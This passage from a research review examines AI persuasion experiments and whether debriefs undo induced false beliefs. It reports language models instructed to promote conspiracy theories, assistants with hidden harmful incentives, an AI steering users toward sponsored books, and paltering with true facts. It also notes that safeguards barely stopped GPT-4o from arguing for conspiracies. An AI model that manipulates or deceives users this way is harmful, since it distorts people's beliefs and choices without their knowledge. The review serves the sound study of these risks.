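Many consent forms also reveal that participants will read or hear from an AI. Revealing this seems to matter less than revealing an intent to persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI wrote the message, others read that a human policy expert wrote it, and the rest saw no label.

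Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points. Compared with the human label, it reduced the effect by 1.0 point, which could also be chance. Older participants were an exception, responding less well to the AI label than to the human one. Most people believed the label they saw.

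Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm opinions about because they wanted messages that would persuade. Wood and Quinn found almost no resistance on topics that people care little about, so a label might reduce persuasion more when the message is about abortion or taxes. The participants also believed they were taking part in a public opinion survey and learned its real purpose only at the end. People who saw the AI label knew that an AI had written the message but had no particular reason to think that anyone was testing how much it persuaded them.

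*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports mixed results from earlier experiments. In one, people rated arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. In another, people disliked vaccine messages that they thought an AI had written. The results probably differ partly because the experiments measured different outcomes. People can rate a message poorly because of its author and still move towards its conclusion, so ratings of persuasiveness are a weak guide to how much a message changes people's views.

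### Knowing that researchers are watching

Everyone in these comparisons knew they were in a study, so none of the comparisons measures the effect of being observed. Being observed could well increase the measured persuasion. Paid participants may read long messages they would skip at home, and some may report a change of mind because they sense that the researchers hope for one. A control group does not fully correct for this, because control participants who have just chatted about cats and dogs have less reason to think the researchers expect a new opinion on immigration.

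*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides two partial checks on whether participants were just trying to please the researchers. In its fundraising experiment, people who talked with the AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. Pleasing the researchers would have cost them money, though not much. The team also followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months after their political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but people who had only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to keep doing so for that long.

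That argument applies only to the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points may have been real persuasion that wore off, politeness, or a mixture of both. Telling these apart would require participants who don't know they're in a study, which in practice means a covert field experiment.

### Who agrees to take part

Selection is harder to study than awareness because people who refuse to take part provide no data. Researchers can still look for traits that make participants easier to persuade, such as trust in AI, and ask whether volunteers are likely to have more of them than the public. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the AI reduced conspiracy belief by a further 2.1 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. If people who sign up to talk with chatbots are one step more trusting than the public, the selection term would be about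 +2 points. The AI still reduced belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust, so this trait alone would not overturn the result.

Other traits could push the measured effect in the opposite direction. Regular survey takers may have been deceived in enough studies to become suspicious, particularly on panels such as Prolific that ask members whether they are willing to take part in deceptive studies. Researchers can reweight a sample to match the public's age or politics, but they cannot correct for suspicion or curiosity about AI unless someone has also measured these traits in the public.

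Telling participants more about a study may change who finishes it. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, 7.9 percent of people who saw no warning dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3 percent of those who saw the general warning and 11.6 percent of those who saw the warning that also revealed the AI's position. The differences could be due to chance, and the first experiment showed no such pattern. If they are real, franker information makes some people leave, and the estimate then describes only those whom the warning did not bother.

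*AI out-persuades expert humans* acknowledges that people who would not choose to have conversations like those it studied may respond differently. The AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it is less likely to depend on an unusual mix of ages or political views. But every subgroup consisted of volunteers, many of whom took part several times, so the result provides little evidence about people who would refuse.

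### Withholding the assistant's incentive

Researchers can reduce the effect of participants' awareness by asking for consent but withholding the fact that would most put them on guard. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some assistants had a hidden incentive that harmed the user, such as to promote risky investments or dependence on the AI, while others had one to help the user, and a comparison group had none. Some versions also tailored their replies to the participant's personality and values.

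The consent form mentioned that some content might involve "mild persuasive language" and that the researchers would explain more at the end. It did not mention hidden incentives. Participants learned of the hidden incentive in their case only after giving their final ratings, when the researchers also asked them whether it was morally wrong. Shen and colleagues treated this as authorised deception, although their form did not tell people outright to expect deception.

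Participants' beliefs changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting changes in either direction and including participants whose assistant had no hidden incentive. If one person moves up 15 points and another moves down 15, the average size of the change is 15 but the net movement is zero. The median change was close to zero, so the typical participant hardly moved. Better evidence of steering is that participants whose assistant had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief.

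The study had no group that knew about the incentive, so it can't show how much the secrecy mattered. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) made a similar comparison between people with and without an interface that pointed out an AI's manipulation during the conversation. Those without it moved 15.3 points towards the belief the AI was promoting, and those with it moved 3.3 points. The 12-point difference is probably near the upper end of what awareness can do, because running commentary on manipulation is far more intrusive than a sentence in a consent form.

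Shen and colleagues hid the incentive from participants, but the participants still differed from unsuspecting users because the consent form mentioned persuasive language and described the scenario as fictional. The fictional scenario also meant that bad advice had few real consequences. The researchers excluded severe harms to protect participants, and they warn that manipulation could work differently when more is at stake. Hiding the incentive did not address selection either, and 72 percent of participants used AI frequently or daily. Participants gave their final ratings immediately after the conversation, so the study does not show how long the changes lasted.

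### Withholding whether the persuader is human

*AI out-persuades expert humans* withheld from its 6,923 participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. If they had known, a difference between human and AI persuaders might have come from that knowledge instead of the arguments.

Across 18,978 conversations, the AI beat every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
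| Ordinary Prolific members | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 points |

The canvassers also raised about 15 pence less than the AI from each £1 bonus. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed.

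Many participants could probably guess that they were talking to an AI even without a label, because its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The researchers never asked participants whether they had guessed, since most had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Some indirect evidence suggests that being recognized did little to reduce the AI's persuasiveness. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, participants rated it as more human, but it became less persuasive. However, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, so the loss of information may have outweighed any benefit from seeming human.

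The comparison between humans and AI is more reliable than the absolute size of either effect because both groups of participants gave the same consent, but awareness can still affect it. Suppose that an AI would move unaware people 16 points and a human would move them 8, and that the consent form halves both effects. The experiment would then measure 8 and 4, reducing the AI's lead from 8 points to 4. If people resist a persuader more once they know it is an AI, the lead could shrink further in countries that require chatbots to identify themselves. No group in the experiment knew it was talking with an AI, and Gallegos and colleagues' reassuring result comes from single written messages, not from conversations in which people can question the persuader.

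## Whether debriefing reverses an induced belief

The classic reason to doubt debriefing comes from two experiments with fake test scores, which Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. They gave 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, the unfamiliar task of reading pairs of suicide notes and picking out the real one in each. According to Wrongful Convictions Blog's *Why Facts Don’t Change Our Minds* (2018), the researchers told some students that they had been right about 24 pairs out of 25, and others that they had been right about only 10. They had fixed these scores in advance and assigned them at random.

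The experimenters then told students that the scores did not measure their ability. The students' opinions of their own ability still reflected the fake scores to a substantial degree. A student who accepted the correction had lost her only evidence that she was good or bad at the task, so she should have returned to her earlier opinion. Psychologists call it belief perseverance when a belief survives the loss of its evidence.

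In the second experiment, observers watched each undergraduate receive her score and overheard the debrief. They also kept much of their first impression of her. The scores did not reflect on the observers, so vanity cannot fully explain why impressions persisted after the debrief.

Some students received a longer debrief, which Ross and colleagues called process debriefing. The experimenter also explained perseverance, or how an impression can outlast the evidence for it. Process debriefing generally removed the students' mistaken views of themselves.

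A false claim should be easier to correct in a debrief than a fake score. After a false claim about a vaccine, researchers can tell participants that the claim is wrong. A student given a fake score of 24 might really be good at the task, so the experimenters could only withdraw the evidence, not contradict the conclusion. However, people usually care more about vaccines than about their skill at the suicide-note task, which could make beliefs about vaccines harder to correct.

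### Why a belief can outlast its evidence

People form their own explanations for what they learn, and an explanation can seem convincing without the evidence that prompted it. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had people read two invented case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either good or bad firefighters, and some readers also wrote down why this might be so. After readers were thoroughly debriefed about the invented cases, their beliefs still leaned the way the cases had pointed. Anderson and colleagues attribute this partly to the explanations people had formed. For example, someone who reasoned that bold people act faster in a fire can still find that argument plausible after learning that the bold firefighter was fictional.

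Conversations with an AI probably encourage people to produce their own arguments more than leaflets do, since participants reply in their own words. If a woman tells a chatbot why she distrusts the official account of an event, a debrief that corrects only the chatbot's claims does not address her own argument.

Retracted information can also keep affecting people's reasoning even when they know it was retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Unringing the bell*, give the example of a fictional newspaper story about a fire, where readers still blame arson after a correction has ruled it out. The correction removes one explanation for the fire without supplying another, which may be why retractions work better when they include an alternative explanation.

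A third possibility is that people forget the correction sooner than the claim. A debrief would then work at first but gradually fail, a pattern known as the sleeper effect. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* reports two experiments in which people rated headlines soon after a correction and again after a delay. Belief in the false headlines rose again over the delay but stayed below belief in uncorrected false headlines. The most durable corrections presented the false and true details together, each with a label.

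Debriefing also has a disadvantage that ordinary fact-checking lacks, because it comes from people who have just admitted to deceiving the participant. Greenspan and Loftus point out that participants may suspect that the debriefing is another trick.

### What a test has to compare

To find out how much of an induced belief a debrief removes, researchers need three averages, all measured at the same time:

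- C, the belief of people who never saw the false claim.
- E, the belief of people who saw it and have had no debrief.
- D, the belief of people who saw it and then had a debrief.

If E is the average belief in a false claim after exposure to it, D is the average after the debrief, and C is the average in a control group that never saw the claim, then the claim's effect is E − C. The effect that remains after the debrief is D − C, and the share the debrief removes is (E − D) / (E − C).

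Participants' welfare depends on whether they leave the study worse informed than if they had not taken part, which researchers can measure by comparing debriefed participants with a control group that never saw the claim. To tell whether the debrief itself corrected the belief, researchers also need a group that saw the claim but was not debriefed. Suppose a false claim raises belief by 10 points, and a week after a debrief only 2 points remain. The debrief may have removed the other 8 points, or participants may have forgotten most of the claim anyway. Only a group that waited a week without a debrief could show which explanation is right, but the duty to debrief is meant to prevent researchers from leaving people misinformed for that long.

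### Standard debriefs and political claims

Clayton and colleagues avoided the problem, at least within one session. They debriefed everyone who saw misinformation but randomized whether the debrief came before or after the questions about belief. People who answered first supplied E, and people who read the debrief first supplied D. A third group saw harmless placebo content and supplied C.

Their first study, of 1,827 people, repeated two earlier experiments, one with misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and one with misinformation about elections. Vaccine misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points relative to the placebo. Among people who had read a standard debrief, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than with the placebo. On these figures, the debrief removed 5.9 points, or about 41 percent of the effect.

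The 5.9-point reduction was not statistically significant. Its standard error was 3.6 points, so the debrief could plausibly have done anything from slightly increasing hesitancy to reducing it by about 13 points, nearly the whole effect. The remaining 8.4-point increase is more certain, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Participants left the standard debrief more hesitant than they would have been without the experiment.

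The election misinformation had no clear effect on the sample as a whole, so a debrief had little to undo. But among Republicans, who already tended to trust elections less, Clayton and colleagues found that debriefs failed on several measures.

They then tried the same design with nonpolitical myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres, on 1,739 people. Standard debriefs worked much more consistently than in the vaccine study, and every estimate pointed towards more accurate beliefs than without any exposure. The most likely reason is that people have little political stake in these myths, but the two studies also used different recruitment websites, which may explain part of the difference.

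Moving the debrief earlier, to immediately after the outcome questions, helped Democrats but not the full sample. Clayton and colleagues had more success when they debriefed early and also required participants to read a detailed fact-check of the claim, then tick a box affirming that they knew it was false and had seen it only for research. In two studies, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this debrief made beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale. The standard debrief had no discernible effect.

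An improvement of that size is suspiciously large for a few paragraphs of text, and the tick box may account for some of it. People who had read that the coronavirus came from a Chinese laboratory had to affirm a statement that included the sentence "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab". Anyone who then rated the laboratory claim as true would have contradicted the statement they had just affirmed. Some may have given the expected answer to be consistent, or to finish the survey. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether participants sincerely changed their minds and whether the change lasted.

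The fact-check probably accounts for much of a debrief's effect on false beliefs. *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* describes an experiment on 896 people in the United States, who received no debrief, a standard one, or a specific one with fact-checks and links to sources. Only the specific debrief significantly reduced belief in the false news. The standard debrief slightly reduced belief in true news, so a vague warning that some material was false can leave people slightly less well informed. Participants liked both debriefs, which made them feel less manipulated and made the study seem more transparent, so positive feedback doesn't show that a debrief has corrected false beliefs.

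### Corrections that name the falsehood

The best evidence on whether a debrief corrects only the details it names comes from the second film experiment by Greenspan and Loftus, because it left some misled people without a debrief for about eight days. The 439 students who completed the experiment watched a film of a theft. Leading questions then falsely suggested to about half of them that a woman's grey jacket was red and that the stolen wallet was a camera. Students then received no debrief, a typical one or an enhanced one. The enhanced debrief explained how memory errors arise and identified the camera as false, but did not mention the jacket.

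The figures below show what share of the students who accepted a false detail in the first session still gave the false answer in the second.

| False detail | No debrief | Typical debrief | Enhanced debrief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera (named in the enhanced debrief) | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Red jacket (not named) | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The enhanced debrief nearly eliminated belief in the false detail it named but barely affected belief in the one it left out. The 18 percent figure overstates how often the false belief persisted, because 10 percent of students who had not accepted the camera at first chose it in the second session anyway. Only about 70 students received the false details together with each kind of debrief, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 76 and 18 percent is too wide to be due to chance.

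Explaining how memory goes wrong evidently did little by itself, or memory of the jacket would have improved too. Process debriefing did succeed in 1975, but the students in that experiment had only one false score to correct, and the experimenter had told them it was fake. Learning how the mind goes wrong may help people apply a correction they have received, but not help them find errors that nobody has pointed out.

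Inattention is a poor explanation for why the typical debrief failed. In the first film experiment, a research assistant read the debrief aloud to each misled student. Five days later, 75 percent of those who had accepted the red jacket still did, as did 63 percent of those who had accepted the camera.

Specific debriefs are nevertheless unusual. *Debriefing works* (Greene and Murphy, 2023) cites a review of misinformation research which found that less than a quarter of papers from the previous six years reported a specific debrief. Such debriefs are harder to write for studies of AI persuasion, where each participant may have heard different false claims. If the jacket result holds in these studies, a debrief that corrects only the worst few claims will leave participants believing the others.

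### One week and six months later

Greene and Murphy followed up readers of an Irish news website who had taken part in a study of fake news about COVID-19 in May 2020. Each participant had seen two of four invented stories. The stories claimed that chilli peppers might slow the virus, that coffee drinkers suffered milder symptoms, that a drug company was hiding complications from its vaccine, and that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy known for misusing Facebook data. In the debrief, participants saw their two stories again, were told that the researchers had made them up, and were given true information on the subject.

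A week later, 1,547 participants rated the truthfulness of all four fake stories from 0 to 100. They had already seen two of the stories, chosen at random, so the two new ones provide a fair baseline for belief without earlier exposure. The corrected stories averaged 18.9 and the new ones 22.1, so participants were slightly less inclined to believe a story if they had seen it and its correction than if they had never seen it. Seeing the corrected stories did not worsen their plans for their own health either. People who had read that coffee protects against the virus were slightly less inclined to drink more of it than people who had not.

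That result meets the ethical test among those who returned, but it does not show how much the debrief achieved, because there was no undebriefed group. Greene and Murphy did not want to leave anyone misinformed during a pandemic. Their comparison stories were also not quite neutral. Fake stories averaged 28.9 in the original study, and the new ones averaged about 7 points lower a week later, even though nobody had yet corrected them. Participants had probably learned to expect fakes from these researchers. Greene and Murphy acknowledge that the follow-up was clearly linked to the original study and that people might be less wary of misinformation from elsewhere.

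The results for memory were less clear-cut. For each story, participants said whether they remembered the events from before the study. People who had seen a story a week earlier were 3.6 to 5.3 percentage points more likely to report such a memory than people new to it, depending on the story. Many of these seem to have been non-believed memories, in which someone still has a sense of having encountered an event but accepts that it never happened. For each story, 18 to 25 percent of participants reported a non-believed memory at the end of the follow-up, after another debrief.

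Immediately after that final debrief, 5 percent of participants still said they believed the chilli story, 7 percent the coffee story, 7 percent the vaccine story and 22 percent the contact-tracing app story. In 2020, many people were ready to believe that a government app was linked to a notorious data company, whatever the researchers told them about the story's origin.

The people who came back may also have been easier to correct than those who did not, since anyone who resented the deception or disputed the correction had a reason to stay away. Of the 4,228 people who completed the original study, only 2,282 gave a valid email address, and 37 percent were in the final sample. In a hypothetical case where 5 percent of those who returned still believed a story but 15 percent of the others did, the true rate would be about 11 percent, more than twice the 5 percent measured.

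A longer follow-up has the same weakness. In *Fool me twice*, Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020) contacted people six months after they had read fabricated political news and received a specific debrief. The 630 who returned were less likely than 474 new recruits to report false memories, both of a fake story the returners had already seen and of a new one. No lasting harm appeared, which is encouraging. But the returners had chosen to come back to a study about fake news, so they may have differed from the recruits from the start. People can also forget most news stories, true or false, within six months without a debrief.

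### Invented childhood memories

Greene and colleagues tested debriefing on a more personal falsehood. For each of 123 adults, they wrote a false story about the participant getting lost in a shopping centre at age five, with help from a relative, usually the participant's mother. They mixed it with three true stories and interviewed each participant twice about all four, encouraging them to recall more each time. By the end, 17 people (14 percent) said they remembered getting lost, and another 64 (52 percent) believed it had happened but did not remember it.

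The interviewer then explained over video, slowly and sympathetically, that the researchers had invented the event and why. Immediately afterwards, 7 percent of participants still believed it had happened. Three days later the figure was 8 percent, or 8 of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey. Memories faded more slowly than beliefs. Right after the debrief, 13 people still reported a memory of the event, but nine of them no longer believed it had happened. At the follow-up only six people reported a memory, and four of them did not believe it.

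Every participant received the debrief, so there was no comparison group, but this matters less here than in the longer studies. Forgetting cannot explain why a belief held by half the sample collapsed within one video call. Politeness is a more serious worry, since participants were answering the person who had just corrected them. To reduce it in the follow-up, the researchers had a colleague who had conducted none of the interviews send the survey, and belief hardly changed.

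None of the people who still believed in the event accused the researchers of lying in the debrief. Four thought their relative had forgotten it, and they may have been right, because many children do get lost in shops. One participant blamed the long conversations, having worked so hard to construct the scene that it came to feel like a memory. That fits the idea that people hold on to what they have built themselves. Memories that were clearer and easier to recall were also harder to retract.

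In other false-memory experiments, more people kept the false belief after debriefing. Greene and colleagues describe one by Oeberst and colleagues, in which interviewers used much heavier suggestion, including guided imagery. A year later, long after a full debrief, about a quarter of participants still accepted or remembered the false event. Children may be particularly hard to correct. In a study that Greenspan and Loftus cite, nearly 40 percent of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory, of choking on a sweet or being abducted by a UFO, after being debriefed.

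### Reconciling the results

The studies disagree partly because they tested different things.

| Study | False content | Debrief | Delay | Outcome | Misled group without a debrief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton and colleagues | Vaccines, politics, myths | Standard and specific | Minutes | Belief, intentions | Yes |
| Greenspan and Loftus, second experiment | Details of a film | Standard and specific | 8 days | Memory | Yes |
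| Greene and colleagues | Childhood event | Specific | None and 3 days | Belief, memory | No |
| Greene and Murphy | COVID-19 news | Specific | 1 week | Belief, memory, intentions | No |
| Murphy and colleagues | Political news | Specific | 6 months | Memory | No |

Most of the disagreement comes from how specific the debriefs were. In the table, every clear failure to correct adults' factual beliefs followed a standard debrief or, like the red jacket, involved a detail that the debrief had not named. Research on ordinary fact-checking supports this. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is wrong. It also concludes that they usually reduce false beliefs without eliminating them, which is less optimistic than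 the best debriefing results.

The difference may be due to where the falsehoods came from. Greene and colleagues invented the lost child, and Greene and Murphy invented the story about the app, so they could tell participants exactly who made it up and why. Most fact-checkers cannot offer such a complete refutation. Claims about vaccine dangers and stolen elections existed long before the experiments. A researcher can explain why such a claim is false but cannot say that they invented it, and participants may hear it again the next day from someone they trust. The same applies to conspiracy theories.

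Delay seems to matter less than the sleeper effect suggests, at least over a few days. Belief in the lost child hardly changed between the debrief and the follow-up, and the correction about the camera held for eight days. But in the experiments on news headlines, corrected beliefs drifted back, so a debrief that succeeds within minutes may still weaken. Debriefs also remove beliefs more reliably than memories, so a study's conclusion depends on which it measures. For most purposes, belief is the better measure of harm. A person who remembers a story about a dangerous vaccine but knows the story is false is unlikely to refuse the vaccine because of it.

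The table includes no test of a specific debrief on a political belief that already circulates, measured at least a week later against a misled group that has not yet been corrected. That is the case that matters most to a board judging AI persuasion studies. The closest evidence shows a large immediate improvement on political claims, and lasting corrections only for claims that mattered less to people. It is reasonable to expect a specific debrief to undo most of an induced political belief for at least a few days. There is much less reason to expect this of a standard debrief.

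A chatbot's improvised claims need specific corrections, which an AI could write. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had an AI argue for a conspiracy theory and then presented participants with rebuttals. The rebuttals lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

### When there is no falsehood to correct

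An AI can also persuade people with accurate facts by choosing the ones that support its side. Fact-checking such a conversation would turn up no errors, so in the debrief researchers can only disclose that the AI was trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues debriefed all participants in their British experiments, yet more than a third of GPT-4o's effect on participants' political views remained a month later.

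Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how disclosure affects a choice. They had 2,012 frequent e-book readers use either a search page or an AI assistant to pick a book from a large catalogue to receive after the study. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the AI was instructed to push those books, 61 percent of participants chose a sponsored one, compared with 22 percent of people using the search page. Participants then decided whether to keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and decided again after a debrief identified the sponsored books.

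Between 30 and 39 percent of participants had kept their book the first time, depending on the version of the study. Learning about the promotion lowered that share by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive AI. In the search group, the share fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it. The figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider, so the drop was probably larger among those the AI had steered.

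A participant may understand the debrief and still keep the book. The researchers had shown only that the AI had a motive for recommending it, not that it was a bad book, so she may reasonably expect to enjoy it. The drop was also about 5 points in a group that had known about the promotion from the start and had seen the sponsored books labelled, so the debrief did more than reveal the promotion. Perhaps it made people think about the AI's influence when they had to decide, which the earlier labels had not done.

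Feelings are even harder to reverse. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, studied people who had received false negative feedback about themselves. Debriefing did not restore their well-being, and some after-effects lasted a day or longer. In other experiments, supposed fellow players shut participants out of a virtual ball game. The kind of debrief reputed to be most effective did not restore their mood, and unpleasant after-effects continued for several hours.

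In another experiment, Miketta showed people distressing film clips without deceiving them. Their stress symptoms fell sharply over the next 20 days but did not disappear entirely. A chatbot that persuades by shaming or frightening people could have similar after-effects, so researchers who tested one would have to plan for distress that correcting its claims might not relieve.

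## Experiments in which AI argues for false claims

The most direct way to test whether an AI can spread false beliefs is to have one argue for something false and measure how much people's beliefs change. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did this with conspiracy theories in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. The first version of the paper appeared in January 2026 and covered three experiments on 2,724 Americans. The current version adds a fourth experiment, for a total of 3,996 people. The researchers use the term "bunking", the reverse of debunking, for an AI arguing that a conspiracy theory is true.

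### Recruiting people who were unsure

The consent form warned participants that the information they received might be inaccurate. Each participant then described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. A language model checked the answers for signs of real uncertainty, and people who failed the check could try once more. Those who passed rated a summary of their theory from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose ratings fell between 25 and 75.

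Each participant then talked with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The conversation ended after ten messages from the participant, or earlier if they chose to stop. Afterwards, participants rated the theory again, along with their trust in AI, their belief in other conspiracy theories and the quality of the AI's arguments.

One participant in the first experiment was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The AI endorsed the theory in its first message, citing supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of metals in the air, then described damage to health and the environment. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, and they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. Few people moved that far, but researchers running such studies have to plan for those who do.

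In the debriefing, everyone who had talked with the bunking AI first read that it might have given them false or misleading information, and answered questions to confirm that they understood this. They then talked with a second AI, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to identify each false claim and correct it with specific facts. Afterward, they rated the theory a third time.

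### How far beliefs moved

The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The table gives the January version's figures for the average change in belief on the 100-point scale, before any correction.

| Experiment | Version of GPT-4o | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Study 2 | Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Study 3 | Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

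In Study 1, the difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Study 2 used nearly the same instructions with the ordinary version of the model, and the results hardly changed. OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories when researchers told it to.

In Study 1, the bunking and debunking AIs changed beliefs by similar amounts on average, but the changes were distributed differently. The debunking AI moved 16 percent of its participants by 40 points or more, compared with 8 percent for the bunking AI. Smaller shifts were more common with bunking. The bunking AI therefore left many people thinking that a theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking AI persuaded a smaller number to give theirs up almost entirely.

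Participants chose their own theories, so neither the researchers nor the review board could confine the AI to harmless ones. In Study 1, bunking raised belief by about 20 points among people who had chosen a theory about COVID-19 and by about 14 points among those who had chosen one about the assassination of John F. Kennedy. These groups were small, and the ranking could change in a larger sample. But the AI was at least as effective on COVID-19, where a false belief might affect someone's medical decisions, as on the assassination, where it almost certainly would not.

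Costello, Pelrine and colleagues also found that participants rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's, learned more new information from it, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI rose by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after bunking, compared with 0.37 after debunking. One likely reason is that the debunking AI had to challenge a theory that participants had just called plausible, while the bunking AI could agree with them. A review board could not rely on complaints to reveal harm in such a study, because the misled participants had the least reason to complain before the debrief.

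### When the AI has to be accurate

In Study 3, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. An AI system with web search then scored the accuracy of individual claims from 0 to 100. The instruction raised the average score for bunking conversations from 77 in Study 2 to 90, almost the same as for debunking. The bunking effect fell to 4.8 points, while the debunking effect stayed about the same.

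Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of bunking conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model had often begun by defending the theory but then argued against it as it set out the facts.

The averages imply that belief still rose by about 8 points in the other 85 percent of conversations, since 0.85 × 8 − 0.15 × 14.4 is close to 4.8. This rise is roughly a third smaller than in Study 2. The January version gives the reduction among these conversations as 67 percent, which does not seem to fit its other figures, because 67 percent is about the share of the effect that remained.

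An AI can mislead with true statements by leaving out the context that would make them harmless, a practice known as paltering. Across the three experiments, bunking raised belief by 8 to 13 points even in the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores. To debrief participants after such a conversation, researchers would have to work out what each person wrongly inferred and supply the missing context.

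A team might reasonably add the same instruction to be truthful, both to protect its participants and because a truthful persuader is easier to defend before a review board. It would then measure an effect of about 5 points, compared with about 12 for an unconstrained model. The lower figure is a good estimate of how persuasive a product with this instruction would be, but it would underestimate what a propagandist could achieve, since a propagandist would leave the instruction out.

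### Newer models and refusals

Study 4 compared four models, including GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model that refused some requests to argue for conspiracy theories. Refusals lower a model's average effect even if it is persuasive when it complies. Suppose a model refuses in 60 percent of conversations, leaving belief unchanged, and raises belief by 12 points in the rest. Its average effect is 4.8 points, the same as the truthful model's in Study 3. But it is as persuasive as the unconstrained model when it complies, so anyone who got past its refusals would get the 12-point effect.

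If a model nearly always refuses to argue for false claims, researchers can establish that without exposing anyone to one. They need human participants only to measure how persuasive the model is when it does not refuse, and to do that they must get it to argue for something false.

### What the safeguards for participants left out

The researchers said they recruited only unsure people because believers and sceptics differ in many ways, and starting everyone near the middle allowed a fair comparison between arguments for and against a conspiracy theory. This choice also protected participants, because the AI never introduced anyone to a theory they had not heard of or pushed a committed believer further.

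The results therefore show how far an AI can move people who already find a theory half plausible, but not whether it could convince someone who thinks the theory is absurd or spread a theory it has just made up. The effect in those cases could be smaller, because people who reject a theory have reasons for doing so, or larger, because someone who starts at 5 has far more room to rise than someone who starts at 55. In the British political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who disagreed at the start moved much further than average.

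For ethical reasons, Study 4 used mock social media posts instead of real ones to measure people's willingness to spread a theory. People may overstate their willingness when the public won't see the post, or understate it because they know that researchers will read it. Researchers would need real posts to find out which of these happens.

### Whether the correction reversed the belief

In Study 1, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points (17.7 in the January version), to 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 2, it lowered belief by 14.6 points, to 3.2 below the start. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect of bunking, which is true of average belief immediately afterward. But the result is weaker evidence than it seems that the false beliefs were gone.

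The last rating came only minutes after participants had read that the AI had misled them, confirmed that they understood this, and heard a second AI explain what was false. By then, they could easily tell which answer the researchers considered correct. Some people probably changed their minds, but others may have lowered their rating to avoid looking foolish, and a rating taken that soon can't distinguish between the two.

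No group heard the bunking AI and then gave a third rating without first being corrected. Forgetting is unlikely to explain much of a 19-point fall within one sitting, but some of the initial rise might have faded anyway after the conversation ended. A group that spent the same time discussing something neutral instead of being corrected would have shown how much. The researchers could have corrected that group right after its final rating, prolonging any false belief by only a few minutes.

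The starting level is also a lenient standard, because the second conversation both withdrew the first AI's claims and gave people new reasons to doubt the theory, including whatever they had believed before the study. In Study 1, people who heard only the debunking AI ended 12.1 points below their starting level, while people who heard the bunking AI and then the correction ended 5.8 points below theirs. The gap of about 6 points may be an effect of the bunking that the correction failed to remove, but it could also have other causes, such as tiredness or a reluctance to trust a second AI after the first had lied. In Study 4, the researchers gave the correction to both groups, which makes them easier to compare.

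Average belief in a conspiracy theory can end below its starting level while some participants remain well above theirs. Suppose nine participants in ten end 10 points below their starting level and the tenth ends 32 points above it. The average is then 5.8 points below the start, but one participant in ten leaves the study much more convinced of the theory.

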